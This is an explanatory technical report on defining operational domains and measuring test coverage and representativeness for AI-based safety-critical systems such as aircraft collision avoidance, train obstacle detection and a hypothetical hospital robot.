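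The resulting table takes up 1.22 gigabytes, but aircraft computers have little memory. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes, while the raw tables for the real ACAS X need hundreds of gigabytes. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore trained nine small neural networks to imitate their table for encounters in which the other aircraft flies level. The networks take up 103 kilobytes and give the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time.

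VerticalCAS is a convenient test case for drawing boundaries and measuring coverage because its true domain is known. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* used part of that domain, with the other aircraft in level flight and up to 3,000 feet above or below. The researchers built a boundary from 622,110 recorded states and checked it at a million points, some inside the known domain and some outside.

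Precision, the share of points inside the new boundary that belong to the domain, stayed above 0.99 at every threshold. Recall, the share of the domain's points that the boundary includes, was 0.633 at the lowest threshold and 0.592 at the threshold for a 10% budget. With a 10% budget, the boundary still left out about 40% of the domain's points, mostly because the budget applies to states like those in the records, and the records contain nothing from large parts of the domain.

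The precision is less impressive than it looks because the known domain is a box, which a list of ranges would have described perfectly. Accepting every test point would have given a precision of 0.789.

In a second, harder experiment, the researchers cut a hole in the data by excluding states in which the aircraft were within 300 feet of each other's height with eight seconds or less to go. The false-positive rate, here the share of test points in the hole that a boundary wrongly included, was 0.547 for the convex hull and 0.042 for the kernel method. When they also gave the algorithm the excluded states as known outside points, the rate fell to 0.0055. In one run with 20,000 anchors, this took 4,389 adjustments but changed only 235 kernels, so most of the boundary stayed where it was.

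Hulls are a weak baseline, though. A standard statistical method that fits a mixture of bell-shaped curves scored slightly higher than the kernel method on all five of the paper's synthetic shapes. The better argument for the kernel method is that the same records give the same boundary whatever order they arrive in, so an auditor can repeat the calculation.

The method also handles categories crudely, because it treats the differences between their code numbers as distances. If the hospital coded wooden doors as 1, glass doors as 2 and steel doors as 3, a recording of a wooden door would raise the estimated frequency of glass doors more than that of steel doors.

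The paper states that its main limitation is that the boundary shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. The porter pushed the trolley past the hospital's glass door every day, so that stretch of corridor is well inside the boundary even though the robot would drive into the door. A wide, empty corridor that the porter never used is outside the boundary. The hospital can use the boundary to see which conditions it has records of, but it has to establish safety in those conditions separately.

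### Why test results depend on frequencies

A trained model that has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same input, so it always gets the same inputs wrong. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) defines the model's probability of failure as the total probability that those inputs occur in use. The same model can therefore be reliable in one place and unreliable in another where those inputs are more common.

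How often a state occurs also affects the requirements. Pai discusses a component that warns pilots about "No Entry" signs at airports. The safety analysis allowed 4 failures in 10,000 flights, then halved this to 2, based partly on the assumption that an aircraft encounters two signs on an average flight. At an airport with more signs, the component would have to be more accurate to be equally safe.

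Hans-Werner Wiesbrock's *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* illustrates the effect on test results with a program that tells cats from dogs in photographs. The program recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its maker has promised a customer in Germany 90% accuracy. Two testers each choose 1,000 pictures.

| Pictures | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
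| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| In the proportions found in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

Both testers judged every picture correctly, but neither test set reflected the population of Germany, which has about three dogs for every four cats. A tester could get any result from 85% to 95% by changing the ratio of dogs to cats in the test set.

There is a way to measure how unrepresentative a test set is. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, use the total variation distance, among other measures:

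D = ½ × Σ |share of each kind in the tests − its share in use|

D is 0 when the proportions match and 1 when the tests and real use share no kinds of picture. It is 0.329 for the first tester and 0.471 for the second. Multiplying these by the 10-point gap between cats and dogs gives 3.3 and 4.7 points, which are the errors in the two testers' results. With more than two kinds of picture, the same multiplication gives the largest possible error.

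Both testers can correct their results by calculating the accuracy for cats and dogs separately and weighting each by its share in Germany, but they lose some precision. The first tester had only 100 dogs, so the corrected figure has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for a representative set of the same size.

Weighting by frequency can also hide a high failure rate for one group. Wiesbrock imagines a train that may fail to detect a person on the track in at most 1 in 100 million cases. Suppose it misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If the groups are equally common, the average is about 1 in 100 million, so the train appears to meet its target even though it misses people with dark skin 200 times as often. Testers therefore have to apply the target to each group separately. The hospital should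 do the same for patients in wheelchairs, who may be only a small share of the people its robot meets.

### Modelling frequencies for automatic trains

Testing an obstacle detector for trains requires the frequency of every combination of track, weather, signals and traffic, rather than the single ratio that corrects the cats-and-dogs result. Nobody has a table of these frequencies. Wiesbrock proposes calculating them from simpler figures with a probabilistically extended ontology, which divides the operating domain into classes and attaches a probability to each.

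The modeller begins with marginal distributions, which give how often each variable takes each value, regardless of the other variables. Weather services know how often it rains, and railway institutes can supply the share of each type of line. In the paper's example, 10% of the track is urban and 40% is for freight. The modeller then states how the variables depend on one another.

Some dependencies rule combinations out. For example, it doesn't snow in warm weather. Suppose that it is cold 30% of the time and snows 5% of the time (invented figures). If the two were independent, warm snow would make up 3.5% of the test cases. Excluding it without changing the totals gives this table:

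| | Cold | Warm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| No snow | 25% | 70% | 95% |
| Total | 30% | 70% | 100% |

Other dependencies are looser. For example, temperatures tend to rise towards midday, and high-speed lines tend to have gentler bends. The modeller describes such a tendency as a curve, and an algorithm finds the combined distribution that stays as close as possible to the curve while keeping every marginal distribution unchanged. This is called an optimal transport problem because it resembles moving a pile of earth into a new shape with the least work. The modeller can also add noise to allow for exceptions, such as a cold midday.

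The result is a Bayesian network, a set of linked conditional probabilities from which a computer can draw test cases. The computer first draws an abstract case, such as a track of five sections that begins with a short left-hand bend. It then picks exact values, so a "fast" vehicle, defined as one travelling at 50 to 150 kilometres per hour, might get a speed of 87. Because the cases appear in realistic proportions, testers can use standard statistics to work out how many to run. Wiesbrock's formula gives roughly 15,400 cases for estimating a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000 to within 0.5 in 1,000, with 95% confidence.

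This approach makes an enormous table manageable by filling in most of the numbers with assumptions. In the snow example, only one table fits the totals, but with more classes many tables fit and the algorithm selects one. It treats variables that nobody has linked as independent, which can be badly wrong. Suppose the hospital's lights fail 0.1% of the time and its corridors are crowded 1% of the time. If these were independent, the robot would meet a dark, crowded corridor 0.001% of the time. If every lighting failure caused an evacuation that crowded the corridors, the true figure would be 0.1%, a hundred times higher. Such rare combinations are often the dangerous ones, so the modeller should look for missing links there first.

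Little evidence supports the approach so far, either. Wiesbrock reports that, in earlier experiments, even rough statistical models gave better results than choosing combinations systematically without regard to frequency. But the German railway project AI-LOK used only a rudimentary model, and a detailed comparison with conventional testing is still to come.

### Scenario frequencies from fleets of cars

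Developers need recordings of traffic to estimate how often one car cuts in front of another and brakes, because weather statistics can't show this. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) reviews statistical work on the safety of automated vehicles and finds that most of it is based on miles driven, while the statistics of scenarios remain largely unexplored.

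Under ISO 21448, developers can accept the remaining risk from a known hazardous scenario only if the scenario is rare enough, so they need to know how often it happens. They must also consider whether the scenario and whatever triggers the failure tend to occur together. Suppose a camera fails in low sun and the failure is dangerous when another car cuts in. Multiplying the frequency of low sun by the frequency of cut-ins would understate the risk if low sun coincides with rush hour, when drivers cut in more often.

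Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, are developing a way to get these figures from customers' cars, because they doubt that fixed roadside sensors would give a representative picture. A car can't transmit everything it records, so their software condenses each drive by labeling what every nearby vehicle is doing at each moment, with one label for movement along the lane and one for movement across it. Searching for a particular sequence of labels then finds, for example, every case in which a car changed lanes and immediately braked.

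Labels alone don't show how dangerous such a case was, since they omit speeds and distances. The software therefore fits a curve to the movement during each action. In the researchers' example, the curve is a polynomial with six coefficients, so a few numbers replace a long stretch of recording and are enough to replay the manoeuvre in a simulator. Counting the cases in a whole fleet would give the frequency of each scenario, and the coefficients would show how its speeds and distances vary. But the project is still in progress, and Reichenbächer and colleagues have not yet decided how to represent the way these quantities vary together, which is also the hardest part of Wiesbrock's approach.

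Even good recordings contain few examples of rare scenarios. Suppose the hospital's trolley makes 200 trips along a corridor and meets a bed coming the other way on 3 of them (1.5%). Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues recommend combining such counts with a range of prior estimates instead of a single one. If staff expected a figure between 1% and 20%, and the hospital gives that opinion at most as much weight as ten trips, the combined estimate is between 1.5% and 2.4%. After 2,000 trips and 30 encounters with beds, it would be between 1.5% and 1.6%.

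These ranges show how much the answer depends on prior opinion, which is useful when experts disagree, but they leave out most of the uncertainty due to chance. With 3 beds in 200 trips, an ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 4.3%. If beds are dangerous for the robot, the hospital should plan for a rate near the upper end until it has more data.

### Logs from permitted places only

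A log from a working system is also biased because it covers only the places and conditions in which somebody allowed the system to run. Waymo's driverless cars, for example, have produced one of the largest such logs. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts their total at 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, all in four American metropolitan areas. More miles in those areas will provide little data about driving in heavy snow.

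The paper also counts reported crashes from June 2025 to April 2026 and estimates the miles driven in each area over that period. Dividing crashes by miles gives very different rates.

| Area | Crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 |

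The mileage estimates are rough because they divide the total according to each area's share of all miles up to the end of 2025. This probably gives Austin, where the service is newest, too few miles and so too high a rate. Even without Austin, the highest rate is about two and a half times the lowest. The fleet-wide average of 5.6 would fall if Waymo moved cars from Los Angeles to Phoenix, even if no car drove any better. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that dividing by miles is necessary but not sufficient for a fair comparison, which also depends on geography, operating conditions and the operating domain.

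Logs can also make a restriction appear justified indefinitely. If the robot bumps into the glass door and the hospital closes that corridor to it, the robot's later logs will contain no glass doors. A boundary based on those logs will exclude the corridor, even if a new sensor has solved the problem. The estimated frequency of glass doors will be zero, although the building has as many as before.

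Human choices bias the trolley's recordings in a similar way. The porter works days and takes the quieter route when the main corridor is full, so the recordings contain no nights and too few crowds. The hospital can correct for the shortage of crowds by giving the recorded ones more weight, if it has a better estimate of how often crowds occur from another source, such as door counters or visiting hours. It can't do this for nights, because none were recorded. Someone has to push the trolley around at night, and along the corridors that are closed to the robot. Kinds of state that are missing from every recording and that nobody knows to look for need a different kind of estimate.

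## Measuring how much of the domain the tests have covered

The invented hospital now has a written operating domain for its robot and a month of recordings that show which conditions occur in its corridors. It still has to find out how much of that domain its tests have reached. Engineers call this share coverage, and they calculate it by dividing the domain into parts:

coverage = parts that contain at least one test ÷ all the parts

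The measured coverage depends heavily on what counts as a part of the domain. Suppose the hospital runs 100 tests and, in each one, picks one of the five values at random for each of the robot's ten factors. The table gives the expected coverage, ignoring for now that some combinations are impossible.

| Parts of the domain | Number of parts | Expected coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Single values, such as "wet floor" | 50 | 100% |
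| Pairs of values, such as "wet floor, full load" | 1,125 | 98% |
| Triples | 15,000 | 55% |
| Sets of four | 131,250 | 15% |
| Complete combinations of all ten factors | 9,765,625 | 0.001% |

Coverage also depends on the width of the bins. If the hospital halves every bin, so that each factor has ten values, there are 4,500 pairs and the same tests cover only about 63% of them. A supplier's claim of "98% coverage" is of little use to a buyer unless the supplier also says which parts it counted and how wide the bins were.

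Some measures combine several rows of the table. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging tests of simulated driving, adds a weighted score for single values to a weighted score for pairs of values. If the tests cover all the single values but only half the pairs, the total is 75% when the two scores have equal weight and 95% when single values have nine-tenths of the weight. Developers can use such a score to compare two test sets if they keep the weights fixed, but they can't use it to work out what share of the domain is still untested.

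### Covering pairs and triples of values

The strictest choice is a full grid, in which every complete combination is a separate part. That is manageable for three or four variables, but the robot would need 9,765,625 tests. Combinatorial testing asks for much less. It requires only that every possible combination of values for any t factors appears in at least one test, where t is usually 2 or 3. With n factors of v values each, the number of combinations to cover is

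C(n, t) × vᵗ

where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t factors out of n. The robot's ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which gives 1,125. They also form 120 triples with 125 combinations each, or 15,000 in all. (The impossible combinations of slope and width, and of people and their speed, remove 20 of the pairs.)

Each test sets all ten factors, so it covers 45 pairs. The hospital still needs at least 25 tests to cover every pair, because any two factors have 25 combinations and each test contains only one of them. Covering every triple takes at least 125. The real minimums are somewhat higher, because 25 and 125 tests are enough only for up to six factors with five values each. The hospital could still cover every triple with a few hundred tests.

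Whether this is enough depends on how many factors it takes to cause a failure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied 15 years of software failures in recalled medical devices. *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (Kuhn, 2023) reports that a single factor caused 65% of the faults, and one or two factors caused 96%. A two-factor fault might appear, for example, only when pressure was below 10 and volume was above 300. Faults in web browsers, servers and databases often needed more factors, but none that the researchers saw needed more than six.

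These programs were conventional software, in which a fault often depends on a few conditions that a programmer wrote down. A neural network combines all its inputs at once, and Kuhn lists as an open question whether failures of autonomous systems also involve so few factors. The robot's failures may involve more, since its stopping distance alone depends on speed, load, slope and floor grip. Suppose it hits a patient only when its speed is in the highest bin, the floor is in the wettest and the patient is in the nearest. A set of 40 tests that covers every pair contains at most 40 of the 125 combinations of those three factors, so it could easily miss the dangerous one.

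Test sets that engineers write by hand often leave even some pairs untested. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, report an analysis of manually written tests at the train maker Bombardier Transportation. On average, the tests covered 78.6% of pairs, 57% of triples and 13% of combinations of six. Spacecraft engineers covered about 94% of pairs with 7,489 tests of a NASA system, according to *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing*.

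Average coverage can also be high when some combinations of factors are poorly tested. In a small example by Kuhn and colleagues, four tests of a system with four on-off settings cover 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values, or 79%. But two of the settings match in every test, so no test has one of them on and the other off. The hospital would have the same problem if it ran all its wet-floor tests at night, when the cleaners mop, and all its dry-floor tests by day. It would have no test on a wet floor in good light, and if the robot failed at night, the testers couldn't tell whether the cause was the water or the darkness. Kuhn and colleagues therefore look closely at the worst-covered group of factors as well as the average.

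### Comparing the tests with the deployment

Coverage of the whole domain gives equal credit for combinations that the hospital meets daily and ones it will never meet. A related measure, set difference combinatorial coverage, compares two data sets directly:

difference = pairs found in use but not in the tests ÷ pairs found in use

A result of 0 means the tests contain every pair found in use, and a result of 1 means they contain none. Suppose the trolley's recordings contain 900 different pairs of values, and the tests lack 45 of them. The difference is 5%, but the list of 45 is more useful than the percentage because each entry describes a test to run. The hospital can also list pairs that are in the tests but not in the recordings. Some of these will be conditions the building doesn't have, and others will be conditions the porter never recorded, such as those at night.

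Erin Lanus and colleagues, who developed the measure, tried it in 2021 on satellite images, using models that decided whether an image contained an aircraft. They described 21,151 images from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California by 12 features, each divided into three bins. The model trained on the larger southern set was less accurate on northern images than on southern ones, while the model trained on the smaller northern set did equally well on both. This seems surprising, since more training data usually helps.

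The differences between the two image sets may explain this. Kuhn reports that 12% of the pairs in the northern images were missing from the southern set, but only 2% of the pairs in the southern images were missing from the northern set. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) reports that the northern images were also more varied overall, covering 93% of all pairs compared with 83% for the southern ones. However, this is only one comparison, and Kuhn writes that much more work is needed to understand how such differences relate to accuracy.

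In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022), Cody, Lanus and colleagues assessed coverage for individual images. They trained a neural network to read upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contained a closed loop, how dense the writing was, and which of 25 regions it occupied on a map of the images made by another neural network. An image counted as covered if all six pairs of its factor values appeared among the upright images.

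| Rotation | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on images with an unseen pair |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 21% | 9% |

Unseen pairs predicted errors well at every angle. Critics of coverage measures had argued that coverage does not correlate with errors on natural inputs, and Cody and colleagues present these results as a rebuttal. But the results for covered images cast doubt on using coverage as evidence of safety. At 90°, more than two-thirds of the images were covered, and the network misread about four-fifths of the covered ones.

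The result also depended on the choice of factors. When the researchers left out the region on the map, the only factor that changed much with rotation, they found no correlation between coverage and error. Similarly, if a hospital left door material off its list, the corridor with the glass door would contain no unseen pairs.

Some gaps matter more than others. In later work on another set of satellite images, Lanus and colleagues deliberately left some kinds of image out of the training set. Leaving out a type of landscape or an hour of day made a statistically significant difference, but leaving out a satellite viewing angle did not. The hospital can learn which gaps matter only by running the tests, which might show that a missing combination of light level and battery charge is harmless but a missing combination of light level and floor wetness is not.

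### Measures based on distance and density

Measuring coverage with bins treats two almost identical tests as different if they fall on opposite sides of a boundary, and two quite different tests as the same if they share a bin. Distance-based measures avoid this by counting the zone around each test as covered.

The simplest version adds up the sizes of the zones. Suppose the hospital runs ten tests with the robot moving at almost exactly 1 metre per second, and counts each as covering all speeds within 0.1 metres per second. The zones add up to 2 metres per second, which is 133% of the robot's speed range, even though nobody has tested it below 0.9 or above 1.1. Counting overlaps only once reduces this to about 13%. Doubling the radius raises it to about 27% without any new tests, so somebody has to justify the radius, just as they would a bin width.

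A convex hull measures coverage by the boundary stretched around all the tests. Once a few tests at the extremes have fixed its shape, further tests inside it do not increase the measured coverage. Kernel density estimation places a bell-shaped curve around every test and adds up the curves to show where tests are plentiful and where they are sparse. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) review these measures in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* and note that the density method has shown promise for larger numbers of variables.

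Distance is most helpful when the domain can't be divided into bins. A traffic scene can contain two vehicles or twenty, so it has no fixed list of variables. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) represents each scene as a graph of road users and the relations between them. A neural network then converts the graph into a point in an abstract space, where similar scenes should be close together. Engineers can look for regions of this space that contain no tests. But the neural network learns what counts as similar from its training, so two scenes that are close together may still differ in something that affects safety.

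The number of combinations limits these measures too. If the hospital ran 10,000 tests and counted each as covering a fifth of each of the ten factors' ranges, one test would cover 0.2¹⁰ of the domain. Together the tests would cover at most about 0.1% of it, the same share as 10,000 cells of the full grid.

### Complete coverage for European aviation

In its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls for test data that cover the whole operating domain "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". The agency suggests dividing the domain into many-dimensional cells, but it doesn't specify how large the cells should be or how to show that the coverage is complete.

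Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a procedure for this. The team, at the German Aerospace Center, sets a demanding standard: every relevant cell of a full grid must contain at least one test. Most of the procedure is about reducing the number of relevant cells:

1. **Grouping.** Engineers merge closely related variables, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. To check that a merger hasn't hidden anything dangerous, they can split the variable again temporarily and see whether new behaviour appears.
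2. **Dependency analysis.** They work out which variables depend on one another, and whether the link follows from physics or only from patterns in data.
3. **Constraints.** They remove combinations that are impossible or harmless. A physical law can justify this directly. If the data show only that a combination is rare, the regulator has to agree to leave it out.
4. **Binning.** They divide each variable into bins, which should be narrower where small changes have a larger effect on safety. The team calls this effect criticality.
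5. **Coverage testing.** They check which of the remaining cells contain a test.

The requirement is then

r = cells covered after the reduction ÷ cells left after the reduction = 1

If r is below 1, the software lists the empty cells. Engineers turn these into new scenarios, run them and repeat the calculation.

The order saves engineers from choosing bins for combinations they will later remove. The procedure needs variables that are continuous or at least have a natural order. Time of day, for example, can be converted to a light level. Door material has no natural order, but the hospital could instead use the share of laser light that passes through the door.

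The team tried the procedure on VerticalCAS, the program that advises pilots to climb or descend. They divided the difference in height into 100 bins, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32, the time until the aircraft are closest into 60, and the previous advisory into its nine values, which gave 55,296,000 cells. They then reduced the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advisory to a single bin each, which left 192,000 cells. The other aircraft always flew level in their scenarios, and they reasoned that the previous advisory mainly keeps the program's advice consistent and doesn't describe the positions of the aircraft.

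Two constraints removed more. One is a limit on the difference in height. A near miss requires the aircraft to come within 100 feet of each other vertically, and the pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second. An encounter with t seconds left can therefore end in a near miss only if the height difference is at most

100 + 53.3 × t feet

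With ten seconds left, the limit is about 633 feet, and cells beyond it need no test. With about 26 seconds or more left, the limit reaches the edge of the domain at 1,500 feet, so it removes no cells. The other constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

The team then checked 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulations against the grid.

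| | Cells | Cells covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the constraints | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
| After the constraints | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |

The constraints removed 60.2% of the cells, but coverage fell because they removed more than two-thirds of the covered cells. Much of the earlier simulation data came from encounters that the team considers harmless. The data were also very repetitive, with an average of about 305 rows for each cell reached. Stefani and colleagues had not designed the simulations to achieve coverage, so the low figure is weak evidence about VerticalCAS itself. The list of 74,415 empty cells is more useful because a simulator could work through it.

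The team's claim that the reduction preserves all safety-relevant combinations is harder to accept. Most of the reduction came from fixing two variables, which removed 99.7% of the cells before the team applied the constraints. In Julian and Kochenderfer's original program, a separate neural network handles each of the nine previous advisories. With the previous advisory in a single bin, one test marks a cell as covered even if eight of the nine networks were never tested on that encounter.

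Excluding cells in which the aircraft are moving apart is also questionable. The height limit allows for the worst case, in which the pilot's aircraft closes the gap as fast as it can, but the rule that excludes these cells assumes the aircraft will keep moving apart. The program under test tells pilots to change their vertical speed, so a wrong advisory could turn a harmless encounter into a dangerous one. Testing only the remaining cells would miss that error.

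These are problems with the example more than with the procedure, which the team describes as a proof of concept. Two of the procedure's steps remain untried, because VerticalCAS had too few variables to need grouping and the team gave every variable bins of constant width. It is also unclear whether regulators will require a full grid. In their follow-up paper, Stefani and colleagues describe one of EASA's objectives as anticipating coverage of pairs. The three variables that still had more than one bin would give 11,120 pairs of bins to cover, compared with 192,000 cells in the full grid.

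### What one test shows about its bin

Even tests that reach every bin wouldn't show that the system behaves correctly throughout each one. In the bin for speeds from 0.9 to 1.2 metres per second, for example, a robot with a patient 1 metre ahead can stop in time from the lowest speed but not from the highest.

*Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles* (Weissensteiner and Stettinger, 2024) proposes reporting this kind of uncertainty alongside coverage. Each test value represents a section of a parameter's range and earns credit equal to the probability that the parameter falls within that section in real traffic. Common conditions therefore count for more than rare ones, unlike in a plain grid.

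They imagine two companies that both claim to have covered nearly all of the same domain, although one has tested it much more finely. In the robot's case, if all speeds up to 1.5 metres per second are equally likely, one supplier could run a single test at 0.75 and let it represent the whole range. Another could run five tests, one in the middle of each bin, and both would report 100% coverage.

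They differ in variance, which measures how far actual speeds tend to be from the speed that represents them. For equally likely values in a section of width w, the variance is w² ÷ 12. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.43 metres per second for the single test and 0.09 for the five. Weissensteiner and Stettinger want developers to meet a target for each measure, so that nobody can reach high coverage by making the sections wide.

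The method chooses test values with k-means clustering, an algorithm that groups nearby values and represents each group by its average. This puts more tests where the parameter's values are common. The method was demonstrated on two types of scenario at a road junction, using recorded traffic to estimate how often different speeds, headings, lane positions and start times occur.

They suggest a coverage target such as 99.73%, the share of a bell curve that is within three standard deviations of its centre. With that target, if the hospital's robot made 1,000 trips a day, about three would fall outside the covered part. The paper offers no argument that this is safe enough. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test automated driving, reports that practitioners still find it difficult to set coverage targets and to judge what level is achievable.

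Variance is also only a rough guide to danger, as Weissensteiner and Stettinger acknowledge. It measures how wide a section is, not whether the system's behaviour changes within it. A wide section of low speeds may be safe throughout, while a narrow one around 1 metre per second contains the speed at which the robot starts hitting a patient 1 metre ahead. Because their scheme weights variance by probability, it also permits the coarsest testing where values are rare, which could include the highest speeds. It also treats the parameters as independent, so it can misjudge how much to count combinations that tend to occur together.

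A test can also reach a bin without exposing a fault there. Stefani and colleagues cite an older model of software testing in which a test exposes a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault disturbs the program's internal state, and the disturbance affects an output that somebody can see. They accept that their own measure shows only that a test exercised a region, and they regard it as necessary but not sufficient for safety. Repeating a test may help, since Cody and colleagues point out that faults in machine-learning systems may not be reproducible and that trying a combination once may not be enough.

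A test shouldn't count towards covering a bin if it can't reliably reproduce that bin's conditions. *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) studies a camera that monitors the area behind a truck reversing towards a loading dock. The driving simulator CARLA lets testers set the sun's position, but it can't reliably reproduce the glare that low sun causes in a real lens. The paper therefore marks the simulator as unsuitable when the sun is no more than 10 degrees above the horizon and shining from certain directions, and assigns those cases to a scale-model truck with real hardware. A coverage tool that used only the simulator's settings would wrongly mark the low-sun bins as covered.

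The hospital needs a similar rule for its own simulator. If the software treats every door as a solid surface, even a million simulated approaches to a glass door provide no evidence about how lidar responds to glass. For each cell, the hospital should record whether the robot passed and whether the test was simulated or run in a real corridor. Inferring safety between test points is a separate problem that requires assumptions about how much the robot's behaviour can change from one point to the next.

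### Complete and representative test sets

EASA asks for both completeness and representativeness. A test set is complete if it includes every required combination, however rare, and representative if it contains combinations in roughly the proportions in which they occur.

A complete set of tests usually gives a misleading failure rate. Suppose "soaked" is one of five levels of floor wetness and occurs on 0.5% of the robot's trips. In a full grid, soaked floors appear in 20% of the tests. If the robot fails on one soaked floor in ten and nowhere else, the grid gives a failure rate of 2%, while the true rate is 0.05%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* argues that, without information on how often conditions occur, the results of combinatorial testing of AI systems can't be related to the place where the system will run. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based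 Testing* adds that test methods that aim for coverage often overlook differences in how much risk faults cause.

A representative set has the reverse weakness. Like random draws from the full list of combinations, 10,000 representative tests would estimate the overall failure rate well but would probably miss a dangerous combination that occurs once in 100,000 trips.

Checking whether a set is representative is also harder than it sounds. EASA's guidance mentions the chi-squared test, a standard statistical test of whether observed counts match expected ones. In their follow-up, Stefani and colleagues found it unsuitable for large data sets. For a given mismatch, the test's score grows in proportion to the number of records, so even a tiny mismatch eventually counts as significant. If 10% of real floors were wet and 10.1% of the floors in 1.97 million test records were, the set would fail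 the test decisively, although the difference doesn't matter in practice.

One of the measures they use instead is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

P(x) is the share of data in bin x when the system is in use, and Q(x) is the share in the tests. D is 0 when the shares match in every bin, and a larger data set does not by itself increase it. On the team's suggested scale, a value below 0.05 is excellent and one of 0.5 or more is a failure. The two sets of cat and dog pictures described earlier would score about 0.36 ("poor") and 0.68 ("fail"). These thresholds are the team's rules of thumb, and EASA has set none.

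The team applies the measure to one variable at a time, so it can miss an important mismatch. If the hospital's tests include the right share of dark corridors and of crowded corridors, but no corridor that is both, every variable still gets a perfect score. The team relies on the completeness check to find such gaps, but that check shows only whether a combination is present, not whether it is as common as it should be.

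They also recommend checking representativeness before completeness, because adding data to fix the proportions would invalidate an earlier completeness check. That reason is weak, since adding a test can't empty a cell that already has one. A greater problem is that filling the empty cells afterwards adds many rare cases, which can upset the proportions again. Keeping separate test sets for representativeness and completeness avoids this. The two sets support different claims, even when the robot passes every test.

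| Test set | Claim it supports if every test passes |
|---|---|
| Every cell of a grid | The robot behaved safely at least once in each cell |
| Every pair of values | No pair of listed values always causes a failure |
| Every pair found in the recordings | The same, for the conditions recorded in this building |
| Cases drawn in realistic proportions | The failure rate in use is probably below a stated limit |
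| Cases chosen by searching for failures | This search, with this effort, found no failure |

The last kind helps engineers find faults quickly during development. But as Weissensteiner and Stettinger point out, it can't support a general claim about performance across the domain.

The hospital can run about 10,000 physical tests in a week, which is enough for more than one kind of testing. Roughly 1,200 random tests would leave about one of the 15,000 triples uncovered on average, and a carefully designed set would need far fewer. The hospital could then draw at least 8,800 tests in the proportions found in the corridors. It should report the two results separately. In the example with soaked floors, pooling them would raise the apparent failure rate from 0.05% to nearly 0.3%, even though the robot hadn't changed.

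## Estimating the probability of situations never seen in testing

To find out how often the robot will meet something that isn't on its designers' list of factors, the hospital has to run it in the real corridors and record what it meets. Suppose ten robots each work two shifts a day for 100 days, for a total of 2,000 shifts, with an attendant walking beside each robot. After each shift, the attendant describes the most difficult situation the robot met, and staff sort the descriptions into types, such as "bed coming the other way". Most types occur many times, but 40, including a burst pipe and a drifting balloon, occur exactly once. (These figures are also invented.)

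The hospital can use these 40 to estimate the missing mass, the total probability of the types it hasn't yet seen, without knowing how many unseen types exist. Some of those types are harmless, and others are the unknown hazardous scenarios of ISO 21448.

### Counting what occurred only once

Take one shift out of the log and pretend that it is the next shift, with the other 1,999 as the record so far. Its situation would be new only if the type appears nowhere else in the log, which means that the type occurred exactly once. Repeating this for every shift in turn gives 40 shifts out of 2,000 that would have brought something new:

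estimated missing mass = types seen exactly once ÷ observations = 40 ÷ 2,000 = 2%

The hospital should therefore expect about a 2% chance that the next shift brings a new type.

Algebra shows why this works. Suppose a type has probability p on each shift. The chance that it never occurs in n shifts is (1 − p)ⁿ, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected missing mass. The chance that it occurs exactly once is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The estimate divides this by n, giving p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The two results differ only by a factor of 1 − p, which is close to 1 for a rare type. When the results are added up over all types, however many there are, the estimate is too high on average by at most 1 ÷ n, which is 0.05 percentage points for 2,000 shifts.

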